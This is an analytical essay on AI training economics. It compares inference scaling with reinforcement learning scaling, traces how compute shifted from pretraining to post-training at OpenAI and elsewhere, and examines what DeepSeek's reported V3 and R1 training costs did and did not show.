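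Base models can probably use some extra inference compute, at least through repeated attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions usually solved more problems on the first attempt, but given 1,024 attempts per problem, the base versions often solved more, especially in mathematics. Part of the effect of training is therefore that a model finds on its first attempt an answer it could already find in many attempts. This is valuable to users because someone would otherwise have to pick the right answer out of 1,024.

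On BoxNet, a planning task, training raised the Qwen base model's success from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that even these gains don't require new strategies, since training may only make rare ones more frequent.

### Who pays for longer answers

The split between reasoning training and longer thinking matters because their costs differ. Ord estimates that the first round of reasoning training raised the total cost of training by only about 1 percent, while the best results needed about 30 times as much inference compute. Leading developers already spent more on running models than on training them. He therefore expects further gains to require ever more compute for each answer, a cost that companies cannot spread over more users.

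Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because the newer model's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The post estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

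Newer models can also be trained to think more briefly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again. Training can thus give a later model the gains that an earlier one got from longer answers, so a fixed split between training and longer answers is hard to defend.

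These replies apply mainly to tasks that some model can already do. As Ord argues, users who want a new capability on the day it appears still pay the high price. Epoch AI cautions that the falling costs may partly reflect distilled models, which do unusually well on benchmarks, and that cheaper hardware contributes too.

Ord's argument also combines two reasons for higher inference spending. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may need more compute for the same amount of work, or it may be completing larger tasks. A programming task that takes a person a week will take many more tokens than an exam question, but that spending is sustainable if it stays small next to the cost of the person's time. Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from inference spending that will become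 unaffordable.

#### Measurements on newer models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares a broader set of models, including more recent ones. It groups models by half-year of release and, for each token budget, averages the scores of the ten best. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, so longer answers cannot explain all recent progress. Newer models could also generally use more tokens before their scores stopped improving, but the gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend.

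The comparison covers different models, so the upward shift includes gains from better pretraining and data as well as from reinforcement learning. The shift therefore does not measure the effect of reasoning training alone, which was the aim of the Claude comparison.

In the newer data, the benefit of longer thinking also varies with training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model can do well on easier tasks if it has enough time, while harder tasks need a stronger model before more time helps.

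His figures for falling costs are much less stable than the scores. The median cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index fell 73-fold a year. A weighted average was 32,000-fold, because at one score threshold the trend started from the expensive o1. Without that threshold, the average was 27-fold. The estimates of catch-up progress varied widely for the same reason.

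### How reinforcement learning scales

Future progress depends partly on how much models gain from more compute for reinforcement learning and for longer answers. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, about half the gain. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute.

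In a later chart for OpenAI's o3, the score rose from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude, which fits this estimate. The released models fit it too. According to Ord, o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. But o3 may also have had a better base model, which would make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was.

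Ord then compared this with pretraining, taking 100 times more pretraining compute to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching that gain would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. The result depends heavily on the conversion between training and inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the GPQA Diamond score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14, or about 1.2 orders. With a factor of 14 for each tenfold increase in training, Ord's million would become about 40,000.

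Epoch AI considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few unlabeled points. Training methods have also probably improved since o1, and a better method can more than double the slope.

#### Published exponents

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the curve directly. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. The pass rate R followed the formula

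R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, and M is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B describes how steeply the curve rises. For the team's preferred recipe, B was 2.01 and A was 0.61. Replacing the loss function with an older one lowered B to 1.77. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

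With an exponent of 2, a reinforcement learning run goes from 10 to 90 percent of its possible gain when its compute rises ninefold. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, pretraining would need more than 10 billion times the compute to go from 10 to 90 percent of its possible reduction in loss. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because one measures correct answers and the other prediction errors. Reinforcement learning on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems improves quickly and then levels off, while pretraining brings small gains over a far wider range of compute.

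The curves that Ord read are much flatter. If the formula ran from 0 to 100 percent, a climb from 20 to 80 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute would imply an exponent of about 0.3. The two results may not conflict, since OpenAI probably trained on many kinds of problems and kept adding new ones, which would raise the ceiling during the run, while Khatri and colleagues reused the same 53,000 problems. Their ceiling rose when they let the model write longer answers. A larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

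#### Whether gains continue at the same rate

In the middle of an S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, so that part looks straight on a logarithmic scale. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of their runs, and the two fits were almost identical. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. Short runs therefore cannot show how far the gains will continue.

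In 2026, two large companies reported steady gains over long reinforcement learning runs. Meta found that Muse Spark's success on its training tasks rose in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, and that it also improved smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports the same pattern over thousands of steps, starting from a base model that had never seen a worked chain of thought. But Microsoft AI also raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during training. Its rising scores therefore reflect longer answers as well as more training, so this curve, too, does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Neither company published the compute used for each step in a form that would give an exponent comparable to that of Khatri and colleagues.

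The returns from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models (up to 680 million parameters) on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where they could check every move. They varied the amount of both kinds of training. Within a run, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same number of points, but models with more pretraining gained more from each increase.

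For their smallest model, with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew. A weak base model gained too little from reinforcement learning to justify a large share, but once the base was good, further pretraining brought diminishing returns. Shen and colleagues found a similar interaction in a language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text. Versions trained on more text, up to 200 billion tokens, scored higher after the same reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The gains of reasoning models therefore come partly from pretraining, and an estimate that simply adds the effects of the two stages will miss this interaction.

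## How training budgets moved from pretraining to post-training

Reinforcement learning works better on a well-pretrained model, so developers have to divide their compute between pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that before reasoning models, most language models got about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. That ratio fell within about a year, while most leading companies stopped making their pretraining runs much larger.

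### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes it as another tenfold increase in pretraining, after a millionfold increase between GPT-1 and GPT-4. The run needed more chips than any one of OpenAI's clusters had, so the company had to train across several clusters at once, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

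OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, but leaked figures for GPT-4 give a rough idea. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis in which GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 A100 processors for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips did useful arithmetic 30 percent of the time, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 about 2 × 10²⁶. The GPT-4.5 estimate is a twentieth of the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used in their regression.

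GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Lockwood lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the prices of GPT-4o. OpenAI soon retired it.

GPT-4.5's benchmark scores give little support to the claim, common since late 2024, that scaling had ended, though some took this episode as proof of it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fits a line relating compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. Extending that line from GPT-4 to a model with ten times the compute gives predicted scores no higher than GPT-4.5's. Redwood Research adds that GPT-4.5 was substantially better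 than OpenAI's other models in many respects, and that it probably had little effective reinforcement learning, which is inconvenient to do with so large a model. GPT-4.5 seems to have gained roughly what a tenfold increase in pretraining usually delivers, but by then developers had found a cheaper way to get a similar gain.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute

Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed the figure for either model.

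Epoch AI attributes the decision to cost. Tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million. In Epoch AI's example, the new reasoning methods let a model with $20 million of pretraining match an older-method model with $200 million, with $2 million of post-training for each. These dollar amounts are illustrative, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. The tenfold saving in pretraining is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

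This explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments are slower and more expensive when post-training a larger model, and the company would have needed more practice problems than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Transformer also cites a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 processors at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months.

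These motives are inferences from OpenAI's circumstances, and other accounts differ. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so all of its progress over 18 months came from post-training. It also says that OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has since fixed them. If so, OpenAI may have avoided a larger run partly because it could not yet do one well. Redwood Research guessed instead that o3 started from GPT-4.1, a somewhat better base, which would mean that pretraining contributed a small part of the progress.

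GPT-5 probably did not take less compute to develop. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of the 2024 amount, or about $480 million. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Zhipu AI, which both published their spending before going public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. No company has published how it divided that spending between pretraining and post-training research, so the shift to post-training is visible only in a small part of the total budget.

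### How fast reinforcement learning compute grew

OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, concludes that this comparison almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25 percent on AIME, a mathematics contest. A model could hardly have scored that high if the compute shown included its pretraining.

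The chart shows no absolute amounts, so Epoch AI looked at DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were close to o1's. Its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that companies were working to raise that to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

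Epoch AI projected that if the leading companies were using about as much reinforcement learning compute as R1 and kept increasing it tenfold every three to five months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs by 2026. Those runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that would take 7 to 11 months to reach. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

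The evidence since then fits the projection but does not confirm it. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the whole training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of that was reinforcement learning, xAI had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on it well before 2026. But xAI published no operation count, and "scale" could also mean processor time.

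The other disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, relays Cursor's statement that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model. This supports the projected ratio but not the projected scale, because the base model may have been much smaller than the leading models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much processor time as GPT-4's pretraining, which would have left room in mid-2025 for about a thirtyfold increase.

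### What open models report

Developers who publish their methods mostly report much smaller amounts of post-training. The units in this table differ, because the reports do.

| Model | Stage counted | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning | under 0.01% of the FLOP |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | under 1% of the FLOP |
| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 1.7% of the GPU-hours |
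| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | All post-training | about 19% of the time before it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | about 20% of the FLOP |
| Composer 1.5 | Reinforcement learning | over 100%, by Cursor's account |

The first two figures are low partly because other companies had already done the reinforcement learning. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI warns that such models are weak evidence of how much compute was used to train o1 or o3.

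Reinforcement learning can also be a small part of post-training compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the GPU-hours used to build a model by continuing the pretraining of an existing one. The continued pretraining took about 35,000 GPU-hours, supervised fine-tuning about 17,000, and the final reinforcement learning run only 763. These figures leave out discarded runs and experiments.

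The share also depends on whether an analyst counts money or operations. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 percent, but only 0.6 percent of the FLOP. The processors ran at well below 10 percent of their peak speed during post-training because much of that stage consists of generating text one token at a time.

Denain and Wu assume that processors reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, an operation in reinforcement learning costs about two to seven times as much as one in pretraining. A developer that spent equal amounts on the two stages would therefore perform about an eighth to a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

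### Environments and human data

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are practice tasks with software for the model to act in and a way to check the result. In May 2025 Redwood Research believed that the supply of useful environments, rather than compute, was limiting reinforcement learning. Epoch AI likewise suggests that post-training compute would have grown even faster than tenfold every four months if developers could have built environments more quickly.

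Some of this spending does not appear in estimates of training compute, such as what companies pay programmers and scientists to write tasks. If models generate the tasks instead, the compute they use can be counted as part of training. Surge AI's revenue of more than $1 billion was more than twice what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. That revenue came from many customers and many kinds of data, so it shows only that human data is a large expense for the industry. AI companies do not publish how much each of them spends on it.

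Leaving out training problems and environments makes compute or software look more productive than it is. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the gains from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems leveled off. A company can delay this by buying new problems as it adds compute. An analyst who tracks only compute will then credit it with the whole gain, and one who measures software as a residual will credit better methods. Redwood Research considers it unclear how much of the improvement from o1 to o3 was algorithmic progress, because the larger training run probably also required many new environments.

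### Pretraining grows again

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had grown so fast that tripling it again would soon cost about as much as tripling the whole training budget, so it would no longer be the cheaper way to scale. New data centers were also about to ease the chip shortage.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its statements suggest that the prediction was right. Lü (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Astra is OpenAI's largest training project. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had pretrained a model on more than 100,000 processors for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but does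 not report how much compute each received.

Estimating a run's compute requires its length as well as the number of processors. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion, but gives no source for these figures. If the chips were only as fast as H100s and did useful work 30 percent of the time, such a run would use about 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's chips were Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwells, so the total could be well above Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, a year after its release. Nothing OpenAI has published about Astra contradicts You's earlier estimate that no company would do a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

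Even less is public about other companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, includes a guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory of the chips it might run on. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the training compute can't be worked out from a parameter count alone.

Total compute budgets grew much faster than the cost of any known training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Infobae's cost estimate for Astra would be 1 to 2 percent of the 2026 figure.

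### Budget share and contribution share

Post-training's share of a budget doesn't measure its share of progress. Suppose a company spends $30 million on pretraining one model and $0.2 million on reinforcement learning, then $60 million and $20 million on the next, with the same methods and prices. The share spent on reinforcement learning rises from less than 1% to 25%, but reinforcement learning could account for more or less than 25% of the improvement.

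Reinforcement learning's contribution depends on how much each stage grew and how much that growth helped. Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that reinforcement learning compute has to grow about a thousandfold to help as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. In the example, it grew a hundredfold, equivalent to two-thirds of an order of magnitude of pretraining, while pretraining itself doubled, or grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning contributed 69 percent of the improvement with 25 percent of the budget. If Epoch AI is right that tripling either stage helps equally, it contributed 87 percent with the same budget.

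A stage's share of the budget can match its share of the improvement. If each tenfold increase in spending on a stage always adds the same amount to the score, a company gets the most from its money by dividing it in proportion to those amounts. On Ord's reading, a quarter should go to reinforcement learning, as in the second model. If the company then doubles its spending on both stages, reinforcement learning also contributes a quarter of the next improvement. In 2024, post-training got only about 1 percent of the compute, so developers could raise reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold for little money. They cannot repeat an increase of that size now that the stage is a large part of the budget.

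## What DeepSeek's reported training cost did and did not show

AI companies rarely publish what a training run cost, but DeepSeek did so for its V3 model, released in December 2024, and later for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Many people concluded from V3's figure of about $5.6 million that leading AI had suddenly become cheap. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put that figure at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Critics replied that the saving was normal, that the figure left out most of DeepSeek's spending, or that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models.

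### What the two figures cover

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the figure is an estimate of what renting them would have cost, not what DeepSeek spent.

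DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. For example, before training V3 with low-precision arithmetic, it tested the method on two smaller models with about 1 trillion tokens. The figure also excludes training the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek also published in the journal *Nature*, gives the cost of adding reasoning to V3:

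| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a trial model that started from V3's base model and learned only from whether its final answers were correct. Its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The $294,000 is what this step costs a developer that already has V3. By the same method, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, of which R1 accounted for 5 percent. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, but left them out of the table.

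MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has reported a similar amount. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1 at about 258,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $0.53 million.

Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining. Based on the training details in the R1 paper, that estimate was probably about ten times too high. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, and DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, R1-Zero would have generated only about 210 billion tokens. Generating and training on them would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 percent of V3's pretraining. R1-Zero accounted for about 70 percent of the hours in the table, so the remaining hours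 cannot plausibly make up the difference. Epoch AI used R1's level as the starting point when it projected that reinforcement learning would catch up with the largest training runs. Starting ten times lower would delay that date by three to five months.

### Where the elevenfold gap came from

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months before V3, is the comparison that researchers can check best. It performed about as well as V3 or worse, according to Sanderson and colleagues, who report that it took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train. That is 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 took.

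The gap in GPU hours came almost entirely from the number of operations, which can be estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters active per token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 11.5 times as much. The ratio of hours is almost the same, so the chips worked at about the same speed in both runs. That speed was roughly 340 trillion useful operations per second, about 35 percent of an H100's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

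V3's speed is surprisingly low because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles the speed of the chip. V3's chips reached only about 17 percent of their top 8-bit speed. One likely reason is that the parameters that process a token in a mixture-of-experts model are often on other chips, so the chips have to exchange data. DeepSeek reports that these exchanges would have taken about as long as the calculations, so its engineers wrote software to do both at once. They also had to work around the H800's slower connections. Low precision seems to have offset these handicaps without making V3's chips faster than Meta's.

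| Difference between the runs | Reduction in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Parameters used per token (405 billion and 37 billion) | 10.9 times |
| Training tokens (15.6 trillion and 14.8 trillion) | 1.05 times |
| Low-precision arithmetic | at most 2 times |
| Everything else that affected speed | at least 0.5 times |
| V3's context extension and post-training | 0.96 times |
| Total | 11.1 times |

The two rows on speed cancel out. Without low precision, V3 might have taken up to twice as long to train, and the gap with Llama would have been about 6 times instead of 11. The doubling is an upper limit because DeepSeek kept some sensitive steps in higher precision.

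The rental price does not affect this comparison as long as it is the same for both runs, but it has a large effect on the dollar figures. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested whether a standard cost formula could reproduce V3's figures. The formula predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours, both close to the figures above, but a cost of only $2.9 million, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 an hour. The paper concludes that V3 follows the known scaling laws. This check makes the reported hours credible for a model of V3's size, but it does not explain how V3 performed so well.

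#### Why fewer operations were enough

The table shows why V3 cost less, but not why it could match Llama while using a tenth as many parameters per token. Part of the reason is that V3 can store knowledge in all 671 billion of its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts designs cut compute by a factor of 2, while Sanderson and colleagues took a factor of 7 to 11 from published results. On a logarithmic scale, sparse experts would account for 28 percent of the 11.5-fold gap in operations if the factor is 2, and 80 percent if it is 7. The rest would come from better data, the V3 team's other changes to the architecture, and anything that made Llama inefficient.

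Nobody has published a version of V3 trained on the same data but without the mixture of experts, so how much each contributed remains uncertain. Sanderson and colleagues credit a more compact form of attention, the mixture of experts and low-precision training together. The compact attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, and low precision reduces the time per operation but not the number of operations. So neither explains much of the gap in FLOP.

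### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* was the best-known reply to the claim of a breakthrough. He accepted DeepSeek's figure and called the V3 team's engineering impressive, but denied that it changed the economics of AI. He said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", without help from a larger model. People who compared $6 million with billions were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

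He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less to train than those models had. V3 was worse than both, and he estimated the gap at about a factor of 2 in training cost, so V3 could have cost about 8 times less than they did and still been on trend. He concluded that its cost was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

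The eightfold saving that Dario Amodei calls on-trend for V3 is somewhat high by his own dates. He describes V3 as close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Including the factor of 2 for V3's lower quality, the expected saving is 4.5- to 6.3-fold. V3's reported $5.6 million would then be on trend if the American models had cost $25 million to $35 million, which still fits his figure of "a few $10M's".

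The argument is a weak test because other rates of progress fit almost as well. At threefold a year, the American models would have cost $21 million to $28 million, and at tenfold a year, $43 million to $76 million. Anthropic's exact cost is not public, and the factor of 2 for quality is a judgment. The essay shows that V3's cost is compatible with steady progress, but it does not establish how fast that progress was.

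How far ahead of the trend V3 appears depends even more on the model it is compared with than on the assumed rate of progress. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall 1.8-fold in the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, but V3 used 11 times fewer GPU-hours than Llama 3.1. Five months is too short for general progress to explain that gap, which has more to do with differences between Meta's and DeepSeek's designs. V3 looks ordinary when compared with a model from a more efficient developer.

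Amodei also had an interest in the outcome, because he heads a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter US controls on chip exports to China. But he gave DeepSeek's cost claim more credit than many critics did, and noted that outsiders can verify V3's size but not the number of tokens it trained on.

### One run and the whole program

Other critics considered the $5.6 million figure correct but misleading, because developing a model costs far more than its final training run. Amodei cites a SemiAnalysis report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and less powerful H20s, though he says nobody outside DeepSeek can be certain this is true. He puts the chips' cost at about $1 billion and guesses that major American companies had only two to three times as many.

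If DeepSeek's fleet of about 50,000 GPUs cost $1 billion, each chip cost around $20,000, and the 2,048 that trained V3 cost about $41 million, seven times the run's rental value of $5.6 million. The whole fleet could supply about 440 million GPU-hours in a year, of which V3 took 0.6 percent. The $1 billion is not a fair alternative to the $5.6 million, since DeepSeek can use the chips for several years, for many models and for serving customers.

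A better measure of V3's development cost would be the compute used for experiments, data and failed runs leading up to it. DeepSeek has not published this figure. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs used 10 to 23 percent of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the research behind V3 and R1 used about $26 million to $61 million of compute. This is only a rough guide because DeepSeek may have tested more ideas for each model it released, and the earlier DeepSeek-V2 had already shown that two of V3's main design ideas worked.

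The participants in the dispute were therefore measuring different things:

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Rental value of V3's final run |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek | Rental value of the step from V3 to R1 |
| "A few $10M's" | Amodei | Training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| About $1 billion | Amodei, based on SemiAnalysis | Purchase price of all DeepSeek's chips |

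These figures do not contradict each other. The cost of the final run is the relevant figure for a developer that wants to train a similar model with methods that are now public. The cost of the whole program is more relevant to who can invent the next method, or who could have developed V3 in the first place. A company with only $5.6 million could not have done so, because it would have had no way of knowing which design would work.

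Sanderson and colleagues also conclude from V3 that better algorithms could still raise capabilities if growth in compute suddenly stopped. V3 only partly supports this, because it matched existing models with fewer operations, which is catch-up progress, and because DeepSeek developed its methods with a large number of chips. The same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

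### The distillation dispute

In January 2025 there were reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek would have benefited from expensive training it did not pay for. Nolan (2025) explained in *Fortune* why the claim was plausible but hard to prove. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its reasoning model o1, but the step-by-step answers users did see could have been enough to help train a rival. To find out what had happened, OpenAI would probably have needed access to DeepSeek's internal data.

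Later in 2025, R1 went through peer review at *Nature*. In documents released with the paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had relied on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek says in the paper's supplement that V3's pretraining used only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. But it acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly.

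Two dates in the R1 paper limit how much of R1's reasoning could have come from o1 through web pages in V3's pretraining text. That text ended in July 2024, and OpenAI released the first preview of o1 that September. The pages could therefore have contained answers from earlier OpenAI models, but not from the public version of o1.

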